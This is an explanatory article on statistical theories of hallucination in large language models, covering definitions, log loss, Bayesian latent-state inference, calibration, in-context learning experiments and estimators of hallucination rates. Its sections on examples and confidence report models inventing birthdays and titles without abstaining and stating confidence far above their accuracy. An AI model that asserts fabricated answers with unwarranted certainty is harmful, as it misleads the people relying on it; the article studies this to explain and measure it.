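# Statistical theories of hallucination in large language models: latent states, posterior probability and unseen facts

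## What is a hallucination, and what terms does a statistical explanation need?

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported output from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and ended the request with "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. The instruction allowed the model to abstain, which means giving an answer such as "I don't know", but it never did.

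Each date has the right form, and a reader who did not know Kalai would have no reason to doubt it. Longer inventions can be just as plausible. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles and years, all of them wrong. In November 2025 they asked newer models what the letters PGGB stand for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports three wrong answers: GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 an investment fund and DeepSeek a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

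Most informal definitions require a hallucination to be plausible. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which excludes gibberish. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, drops this condition and counts any false information that a language model outputs as a hallucination.

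### False claims and unfaithful ones

The word also has an older meaning, and a statement can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The word came to cover fluent but false claims about the world only when people began asking models open questions without providing a document.

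Liu and colleagues illustrate the clash with a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Suppose a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might disagree because the reply is true. In a plainer case from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

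*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls the two kinds factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. Many papers prefer the words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", but their definitions vary. In one common scheme, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source cannot confirm, even if it is true; for Kalai and colleagues, it is a statement that contradicts the training data or external reality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that a test of factuality needs an outside authority on what is true, while a test of faithfulness needs only the evidence that the model was supposed to use. Some researchers would use "hallucination" only for failures of faithfulness.

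Liu and colleagues try to cover both with one definition. An evaluator must first name a reference world (a document, a database or the real world) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown in that world, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The main benefit seems to be that this makes the evaluator's assumptions visible. The definition is slightly narrower than the informal meaning, because claims that the reference world neither supports nor contradicts are "unknown" and do not count.

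The statistical theories mostly concern false claims about the world. They describe what a model will output when it can rely only on its training, as in the birthday example. Each theory replaces the informal meaning of hallucination with its own formal definition, and some of these definitions avoid the disputes over the term. For example, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, without specifying which texts belong in each group.

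### A language model as a probability distribution

For these theories a language model is a probability distribution over strings of text. The model builds it up one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

$$q(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

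To write text, the program draws a token from the forecast, appends it, and repeats. If a model gives "15" a probability of 0.04 as the day of a birthday, and then "06" a probability of 0.1 as the month, it will output 15 June in 0.4% of draws (ignoring the hyphen). A model that spreads its probability over the whole calendar will therefore tend to produce a different date at each attempt. If all 365 dates are equally likely, three attempts will give three different dates more than 99% of the time.

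The probabilities come first from pretraining, the stage in which developers fit the model to a very large body of text. The usual objective is log loss, also called cross-entropy. When the next token arrives, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given it. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Write $p$ for the distribution that the text really comes from and $q$ for the model. The average loss is

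$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log q(x)\right]$$

What would a perfect minimiser look like? Compare the loss of any model $q$ with the loss of $p$ itself:

$$L(q) - L(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \;\ge\; -\log 1 = 0$$

The first inequality holds because minus the logarithm is a convex function, so its average is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The second holds because averaging $q(x)/p(x)$ under $p$ adds up probabilities under $q$, whose total cannot exceed one. So $p$ is the unique best model. The same reasoning applies after every opening that real text contains, so the ideal model's prediction for the next token is the true conditional distribution, which is how often each token follows that opening.

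The training loss does not depend on whether a statement is true. Suppose that in a corpus the words "The capital of Australia is" are followed by "Canberra" nine times in ten and by "Sydney" once. A model achieves the lowest average loss, 0.325, by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1. If it instead gave the correct answer 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01, its average loss would rise to 0.470 because of the large loss each time "Sydney" appeared. OpenAI notes that pretraining supplies examples of fluent text, with no statement labelled true or false.

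Log loss does not necessarily produce falsehoods by itself, though. If every training text were true and the supply infinite, the perfect predictor would output no falsehoods, as Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. A statistical explanation therefore has to identify a departure from these conditions. One possible departure is that the corpus is finite. A model can learn spelling from examples because it follows patterns, but no pattern yields the birthday of a person the corpus never mentions. Another is that the opening of a text may not be enough to determine what kind of text it is.

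### Hidden sources and Bayes' rule

Take a sports report that is about either chess or football. A reader who sees only the first few words may not know which. The sport is then a latent state, an unobserved feature of the text's source that determines which continuations are likely. Topic, author, task and the set of facts that a writer relies on can all play this part. (A network's internal activations, which engineers call hidden states, are something else.)

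Suppose that the two sports are equally common. These starting probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, are the prior. The word "match" has probability 0.02 at the next position in a chess report and 0.06 in a football report, and the reader now sees it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each sport. Multiply its prior by the probability that it gave to the observed word, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

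$$P(\text{football} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.06}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.06} = \frac{0.03}{0.04} = 0.75$$

The updated probabilities, 0.25 for chess and 0.75 for football, are the posterior. The probability that the next word is "goal" is 0.001 in chess reports and 0.05 in football reports. For simplicity, these figures do not depend on whether "match" came before.

| Report | Prior | P("match") | Posterior | P("goal") | Posterior × P("goal") |
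|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Football | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0375 |
| Sum | 1 | | 1 | | 0.03775 |

The forecast for "goal" is about 0.038. Before "match" appeared it was 0.0255, the plain average of the two rates. A distribution made by averaging over latent states in this way is a mixture, and the mixture with posterior weights is the posterior predictive distribution. In general, with $z$ for the latent state,

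$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z p(\text{next} \mid z, \text{text})\; p(z \mid \text{text})$$

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) bases a theory of language models on this formula. In the theory, each training document has a latent "concept", drawn from a prior, that governs how its tokens follow one another. In one example, the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". The first two lines are evidence for a concept under which a nationality follows a name, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

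If texts come from a mixture of sources, the posterior predictive distribution is the true conditional distribution, so predicting it minimizes expected log loss. The argument therefore doesn't require a component inside the network that stores a prior and applies Bayes' rule. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the training distribution exactly. How closely a trained network does so is an empirical question.

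### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability turn out true. Kalai and colleagues borrow an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if, among the days given the same probability of rain, it rains on that fraction of them. The sports forecast is calibrated in this sense because "goal" comes next in about 3.8% of all reports with "match" in that position, although the rate is far lower in the chess reports and higher in the football ones.

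Good calibration doesn't guarantee correct answers. Someone who gives each date a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday is about as well calibrated as possible, but would almost always guess the date wrong. Minimising log loss pushes a model towards calibration. If a model gives 0.7 to a set of continuations that occur 60% of the time, its average loss on predicting whether the continuation falls in that set is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its rate of correct answers. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred responses. Log loss directly calibrates only predictions of text, however, and whether the model is also calibrated about the truth of claims depends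 on how much of the text is true.

Forecasts can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which more information can remove. In the example, the reader doubts which sport the report is about, but if "goal" appears, the probability of football rises from 0.75 to 0.993. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that remains. A reader who knows the report is about football still cannot say whether the next word will be "goal", only that it will be in 5% of cases.

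Kalai's birthday is an example of the first kind, since checking a record would settle it. The boundary depends on what information we count as available. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. More training text would not reveal what this user meant, but asking the user would. We can't distinguish the two kinds from the forecast alone, since a probability of 0.5 can come from either a fair coin or ignorance of a fact that is in every encyclopedia.

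### What "confidence" can mean

People describe hallucinations as confident, but "confident" has at least three senses. It can refer to token probability, the probability the model assigns to its own output. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for long answers, so researchers often correct for length. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) takes the $n$-th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens. This correction can hide doubt about an important token. An answer whose four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.52, even if the doubtful token is the date and the others are filler words.

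Confidence can also mean agreement among repeated samples, such as how many of ten responses to the same question give the same answer. Agreement and token probability differ when one answer has several wordings. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It is Paris" gives each string a probability of 0.5, but its answer is always Paris. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that agreement doesn't prove an answer is true, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

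The remaining sense of confidence is assertive wording or a stated figure such as "95% sure", which the model generates like the rest of its text. Wording can be assertive even when repeated answers disagree. The DeepSeek birthdays varied from one attempt to the next, yet each came as a bare date without a hedge. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy and token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. The models got between 16% and 29% right. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same questions. In the worst cases, the models expressed strong confidence while their token probabilities were widely spread. These models were close to guessing, which leaves the most room for overstatement, so the size of the gap may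 not carry over to models that know the material. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of their stated figures were near the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong, and the spread of the token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better than the stated figures did.

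A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), also finds stated confidence less reliable than token probability and more prone to overconfidence. But the ranking is not settled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one comparison in which stated confidence was better calibrated, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among samples did better than stated confidence. Its own experiments show that which one appears best can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

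## Does a language model infer the hidden source of the text it continues?

Some theories of hallucination assume that a trained language model's forecasts are close to the posterior predictive distribution, the average over possible sources that gave the forecast for "goal" in the sports report. With $z$ for the latent state and $q$ for the model, the assumption is

$$q(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) \;\approx\; \sum_z p(\text{next} \mid z, \text{prompt})\; p(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

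The sum describes the training text. How closely a trained network matches it depends on more than the training loss.

### What the loss guarantees

The average log loss splits into two terms, as Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show in a slightly different form:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid \text{prompt})\big)\big]$$

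The entropy $H$ is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra loss from using $q$ when the text follows $p$, and it is zero only if the two agree. For example, if the ideal forecast is 0.75 for football and 0.25 for chess, a model that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has an extra loss of about 0.05. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, so for text from a mixture of sources it pushes the model towards the posterior predictive distribution.

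The rest is assumption. The network must be able to represent the ideal forecast, and training must find it. Müller and colleagues note that one common design, a transformer without information about token positions, cannot count repeated inputs, so it cannot match any posterior that depends on such counts. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.)

The guarantee also covers only prompts that the training distribution can produce. If a prompt has probability zero, the true conditional distribution is undefined and the loss does not constrain the output. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks to answer 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. All of them learned this, but their outputs differed for inputs between 0 and 1.

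The training loss constrains a model's predictions, not how the sources of the text are described. Many different sets of latent states can generate exactly the same text, so calling the latent state a topic or an author is the theorist's choice.

### The origin of the idea

Xie and colleagues introduced this view to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing its weights. GPT-3 did this when it gave Marie Curie's nationality. The ability was puzzling because nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples, which look quite unlike ordinary text.

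In their theory, a hidden Markov model generates each document by moving at random between hidden states, each of which emits a token. The latent concept $\theta$ sets the probabilities of these moves and stays fixed for the whole document, so a model must infer the concept from earlier sentences to predict later ones well. A prompt consists of $n$ independent examples, all generated under one concept $\theta^*$ and separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

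The joins between examples are a problem. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is improbable under every concept. To see whether the examples can outweigh this noise, compare the posterior of a wrong concept $\theta$ with that of the right one:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\; e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

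If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the wrong concept loses weight exponentially. At $-0.5$, ten examples multiply its relative weight by $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens for every wrong concept if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens in each example. The left side is the evidence that one example provides against $\theta$, token by token. The right side bounds the damage from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter. Longer examples therefore help, including through the tokens of the input. When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity.

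This result is fairly limited because it concerns only the top answer, not the full set of probabilities, and requires the right concept to be among those in training. If some concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, Xie and colleagues can only bound the additional error, and this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. Confusing two such concepts does less harm, since they produce similar outputs.

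They then built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents made from five concepts, with about 10 million tokens in total. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older design that processes tokens one at a time) and measured how often each chose the right answer. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, the accuracies were as follows.

| Model | 50-token vocabulary | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
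| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. It did not rise when the training documents came from a single concept, and in-context learning failed when transitions between tokens in those documents were random. The mixture of concepts therefore seems to matter, at least in this setting. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts, which were latent states the model had not seen in training.

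GINC gives only indirect support for the Bayesian account, because a model can choose the right token even when its probabilities are wrong. One result also fits the account poorly. When Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in all 24 orders, the accuracy of a four-layer transformer differed by 10–40% between orders.

### Tests against an exact posterior

A stricter test compares all of the model's probabilities with the correct ones. The true sources of natural language are unknown, so researchers run this test on tasks built so that they can compute the posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used a secret one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto 20 others. After the model has seen 15 input-output pairs, five outputs remain, and an ideal predictor gives each a probability of 0.2. The training set held only 100,000 of the roughly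 $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings, so memorising them would not have helped.

A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.0008 nats of the exact forecast (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). On a second task, tracking the state of a hidden Markov model, the divergence was 0.0001. For this task the paper also reports a total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two forecasts give to any event, of 0.018. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, allows at most 0.007 for so small a divergence. One of the two figures may therefore be wrong, but both indicate a close match.

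In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) asked whether the match depends on the prior. They trained one transformer on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. On the same tosses of 20% and 80% coins, the first model's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding gap between exact Bayesian predictors with these two priors was 2.290 bits.

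Models needed more capacity to infer harder structure. In one task, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values, and the assignment of symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of two-layer models was 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs did better, with an excess loss of 0.124. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040, close to the optimum of 0.038. A model may therefore fail to infer a hidden source because it is too small or has had too little training.

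Feder and Urbanke also tested a transformer on a source outside its training family. They trained it on symbols made of two independent parts, then shuffled the labels so that the parts were no longer independent. An exact Bayesian predictor with the original prior can't represent this dependence, and in theory its excess loss should approach 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's excess loss was 2.299 and the transformer's was 2.309, so the Bayesian account also predicted the size of the trained model's error.

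A language model doesn't always infer the hidden source. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) estimate a model's posterior from its own output. In one test, they prompted the model with 32 coin tosses, five of them heads, let it continue the sequence many times, and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares approximates the model's posterior for the coin's bias, and it closely matched the exact posterior. In a regression task with eight training problems, the method again recovered the right posterior for prompts from those problems. For prompts from new problems, the result matched neither the posterior based on the eight problems nor the one based on the wider population from which they came. The researchers don't know whether the model or the method was at fault.

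As Aswadi and colleagues increased the number of training problems, their models moved towards the posterior based on the wider population of problems, reproducing an earlier finding. This departs from the ideal, because log loss on the training distribution favours the posterior based on the training problems alone. It is probably useful, though, because it lets a model handle sources it has never seen. The effect of the number of training problems might also help explain why models failed on new concepts in GINC, where they had only five concepts to learn from.

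### Posterior beliefs inside the network

Matching forecasts do not show that the network represents the source. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the posterior in the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text.

One of their illustrations is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit is next and that a 0 will follow it. Someone who sees "10" also gives the next bit even odds, but the bit after that is a 1 with probability 0.75. The two readers have the same forecast for the next token but different posteriors over the hidden state, so a model that kept only the next-token forecast would predict later tokens less accurately.

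Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on data from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's possible posteriors over those states form a fractal inside a triangle. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the model's 64-dimensional activations to the ideal posteriors, the fractal appeared in the map's output. It emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which posterior belonged to which input.

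Shai and colleagues also studied a process in which many different posteriors give the same next-token forecast. They compared distances between the model's activations with distances between the ideal posteriors, and the two agreed closely ($R^2 = 0.95$). Distances between next-token forecasts explained much less ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model therefore stored more information about the hidden state than it needed to predict the next token. The processes had only three to five hidden states, and the study did not test whether the network computes the posteriors by anything like Bayes' rule. For natural language, a full posterior would have more dimensions than the activations, so a model could at best store a compressed version.

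### Where real language models depart from Bayes

The models in these tests were trained only on the task. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead examined general-purpose models, including Llama-2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-4. They had no exact posterior for these models, so they tested a property that any Bayesian predictor must have on suitable data.

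The data must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with coin tosses or patients in a trial. De Finetti proved that a predictor treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable exactly when its forecasts come from a mixture of sources, each generating independent observations. Exchangeability implies the martingale property: given the data so far, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one, averaged over the possible observations in between.

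Take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything, and suppose it has shown three heads in four tosses. The posterior predictive probability of heads is 2/3. If the predictor now generates a head itself, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it generates a tail, it falls to 4/7. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A Bayesian predictor thus learns nothing, on average, from data it generated itself. Falck and colleagues call a violation of this property an "introspective hallucination", which is different from a false claim about the world.

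Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, models fell outside the range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were written descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues conclude that the experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

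This seems right for exact inference on exchangeable data, but it is weaker evidence against the broader claim. A list of numbers on the web may have a trend, and an ideal predictor of web text would allow for that, so its forecasts need not satisfy the martingale property. Small errors also accumulate. If a model departs from the ideal with probability 1% at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had further training with a different objective, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why they did worse than the largest GPT-3 on the coin tosses.

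There is some evidence that models can learn exchangeability when their training data have it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on psychology experiments. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and earlier trials had no bearing on later ones. When the researchers shuffled the earlier trials into 50 random orders, the models' predictions hardly changed.

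In general, though, the order of examples does affect language models, and *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) points to a related tendency to overlook evidence in the middle of a long prompt. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how much order effects increase a model's loss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the examples in one order and 0.5 in the other. Its average log loss over the two orders is 0.399. A forecast that averaged the two probabilities would give 0.7, for a loss of 0.357, so order sensitivity adds 0.042. Chlon and colleagues trace the effect to the positional encoding, the component that represents each token's position in the text.

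Their title is somewhat stronger than this argument supports. Averaging over orders always removes the order effect, but the average may still be far from the Bayesian forecast, and they need separate measurements to show that it is close. Also, a user who asks a question once sees only one order, so they get either the 0.9 or the 0.5 and can't tell which.

### When the exact posterior is the problem

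A perfectly Bayesian model could still make poor forecasts. Müller and colleagues give the example of a predictor that considers only two kinds of coin, one with a 0.3 chance of heads and one with 0.6, when the actual coin is fair. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would give the right forecast, 0.5, but the posterior doesn't converge to them. If half of all tosses are heads and the two kinds start out equally likely, the posterior changes as follows.

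| Tosses | Posterior for the 0.6 coin | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.661 | 0.498 |
| 50 | 0.966 | 0.590 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.600 |

The forecast is almost perfect after ten tosses and then gets worse. Each pair of one head and one tail has probability 0.24 under the 0.6 coin and 0.21 under the other, so each pair multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.6 coin by 1.14. The posterior weights are the probabilities that each coin alone produced all of the tosses, so they converge on the better of the two wrong coins even though a mixture of both would give a more accurate forecast.

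The same happens with curves. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on functions with a single step, either up or down, and then gave it points from a function that steps up and later down again. An equal mixture of two training functions would fit these points perfectly, but each function alone fits part of the data very badly. The posterior therefore gives both little weight, and the prediction is much too flat. More data would not help, because each function would fit more points badly.

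Whenever the real source is absent from training, the posterior can therefore put nearly all its probability on a source that did not produce the text. A high probability does not show whether this has happened. If some training documents had combined two sources, the combination would have been a latent state too, and the posterior could have concentrated on it.

### What an approximate match still allows

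Suppose that a model's KL divergence from the ideal predictor averages 0.01 nats over prompts from the training distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two assign to any event then differ by at most 0.07 on average. If the ideal predictor would produce a false continuation 30% of the time on these prompts, the model must do so at least 23% of the time. A theory of the ideal predictor's errors can therefore apply to a real model.

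The bound is an average, so it allows large departures on rare prompts. A type that accounts for one prompt in a thousand could have an average divergence of 10 nats, enough for the model to give a probability of 0.00005 to a token to which the ideal predictor gives probability 1. The divergence also adds up over an answer. At 0.01 nats per token, it reaches 1 nat after 100 tokens, and the permitted difference in probability grows from 0.07 to 0.71. This is a particular problem for methods that infer a model's uncertainty from its own long continuations. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also describes Bayesian behaviour as only approximate in this setting.

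We don't know the average divergence for actual language models, because developers can measure the total loss but would need the true distribution of human text to split it into entropy and divergence. The small gaps in synthetic tasks make it plausible that the divergence is also small for large models on common kinds of text. The Bayesian account is therefore safest when applied to short answers that pretrained models give to familiar kinds of prompt. It is also safer for predicting how often errors occur across many prompts than for predicting a model's answer to one of them.

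## How does doubt about the hidden source turn into false answers?

A model can infer the source of a text as well as the evidence allows and still answer falsely. If a prompt fits two sources, the posterior predictive distribution includes answers from both, and a model that samples from it will sometimes give an answer from the wrong one. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of hallucination on this idea and proposes a way to estimate how often such errors occur.

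In one example of in-context learning, a prompt has four news items labelled Sports, Science, World and Business, followed by an unlabelled item about defeated British canoeists. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, answered "Sports" 18 times out of 24. The other six answers were wrong, and included "Olympics", "Athletics" and "Entertainment". But "Olympics" is a sensible answer if the labeller was using the narrowest label that fits, and four examples don't completely rule this out.

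### Likely sets and hallucination rates

Jesson and colleagues call the latent state a mechanism, written $f$. Here it is the rule that connects queries to responses. For a query $x$, a likely set $A(f,x)$ is any set of responses that the mechanism produces with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

$$P(y \in A(f,x) \mid f, x) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

In practice, ranking responses by their probability under $f$ and cutting off the least probable ones gives the likely set. If the mechanism is a straight line plus bell-shaped noise and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the likely set can be the central 95% interval around the line. A hallucination is a response outside the likely set of the true mechanism, $f^*$.

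This definition does not depend on whether a response is true. If every example in a prompt repeats a popular myth, another myth is in the likely set and the correct answer may be outside it. Even a model that reproduced the mechanism exactly could have a hallucination rate of up to $\epsilon$, because the mechanism itself sometimes produces improbable responses.

The true hallucination rate is the probability that the model's response to $x$, given the $n$ examples $D_n$ in the prompt, falls outside the true mechanism's likely set:

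$$h^*_\epsilon(f^*, x) = P(y \notin A(f^*, x) \mid D_n, x)$$

Nobody using the model knows $f^*$, so Jesson and colleagues average this rate over the posterior. The result is the posterior hallucination rate (written here as a sum, for a finite number of mechanisms):

$$h_\epsilon(x) = \sum_f p(f \mid D_n)\; h^*_\epsilon(f, x)$$

Suppose only two labelling rules are possible for the canoeists. The broad rule always gives "Sports" and has posterior probability 0.7, while the narrow rule always gives "Olympics" and has probability 0.3. A model that samples from the posterior predictive distribution answers "Sports" 70% of the time, whichever rule is true.

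| True rule | Posterior | Error rate when sampling | Error rate when always answering "Sports" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Posterior average | | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The posterior hallucination rate is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. More examples would reduce it. If each new example with a broad label is three times as probable under the broad rule as under the other rule, two of them raise the odds from 7:3 to 21:1. The posterior probability of the broad rule is then about 0.95, and the hallucination rate when sampling falls to about 0.095.

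Always giving the likelier answer does better on average than sampling, with error rates of 0.30 and 0.05. These rates can't be reduced further because no single answer is correct under both rules. Always giving the likelier answer also hides the doubt, because a user who asks repeatedly gets the same answer each time, right or wrong, whereas sampling would produce both labels.

Suppose there are many rules with posterior weights $w_i$, and each gives a different answer. An answer sampled from the posterior is wrong with probability $1 - \sum_i w_i^2$, and the most likely answer is wrong with probability $1 - \max_i w_i$. For a stranger's birthday, with 365 equally likely dates, both probabilities are 364/365. Choosing the most likely answer therefore reduces errors only if the posterior favours some answers over others.

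### Estimating the rate from a model's own output

A language model does not supply a list of mechanisms with their posterior probabilities. Jesson and colleagues' estimator needs only generated text and its log probabilities:

1. The model continues the prompt with a new query and response. The program appends them and repeats until the context contains $N$ examples, of which $N-n$ are imagined.
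2. With this longer context, the model generates $K$ responses to the original query. The program computes their log probabilities and takes the $\epsilon$ quantile as a cut-off.
3. With only the original $n$ examples, the model generates another $K$ responses. The program counts how many have log probabilities below the cut-off when it scores them in the longer context.
4. The program repeats this for $M$ separately imagined contexts and averages the results.

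In the labelling example, about 70% of the generated contexts would continue with broad labels. "Olympics" is improbable after these, so 30% of the ordinary responses fall in the tail. The other contexts would continue with narrow labels, so 70% of the responses fall in the tail. The average is again 0.42. If the program generated no examples, it would compare the model with itself, and the estimate could not exceed about $\epsilon$ however uncertain the model was.

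Doob's theorem, from 1949, justifies using imagined examples in place of mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism comes from the prior and generates endless data. Under general conditions, the posterior average of a quantity $h(f)$ then converges with probability one to its value for that mechanism. Continuing a prompt forever with the posterior predictive distribution is therefore equivalent, as far as $h(f)$ is concerned, to drawing a mechanism from the posterior.

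Jesson and colleagues credit the sampling step to the martingale posterior of Fong, Holmes and Walker. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the general form, in which a statistician fits parameters to the data plus generated examples. Aswadi and colleagues did something similar when they estimated a coin's bias from continued sequences of tosses.

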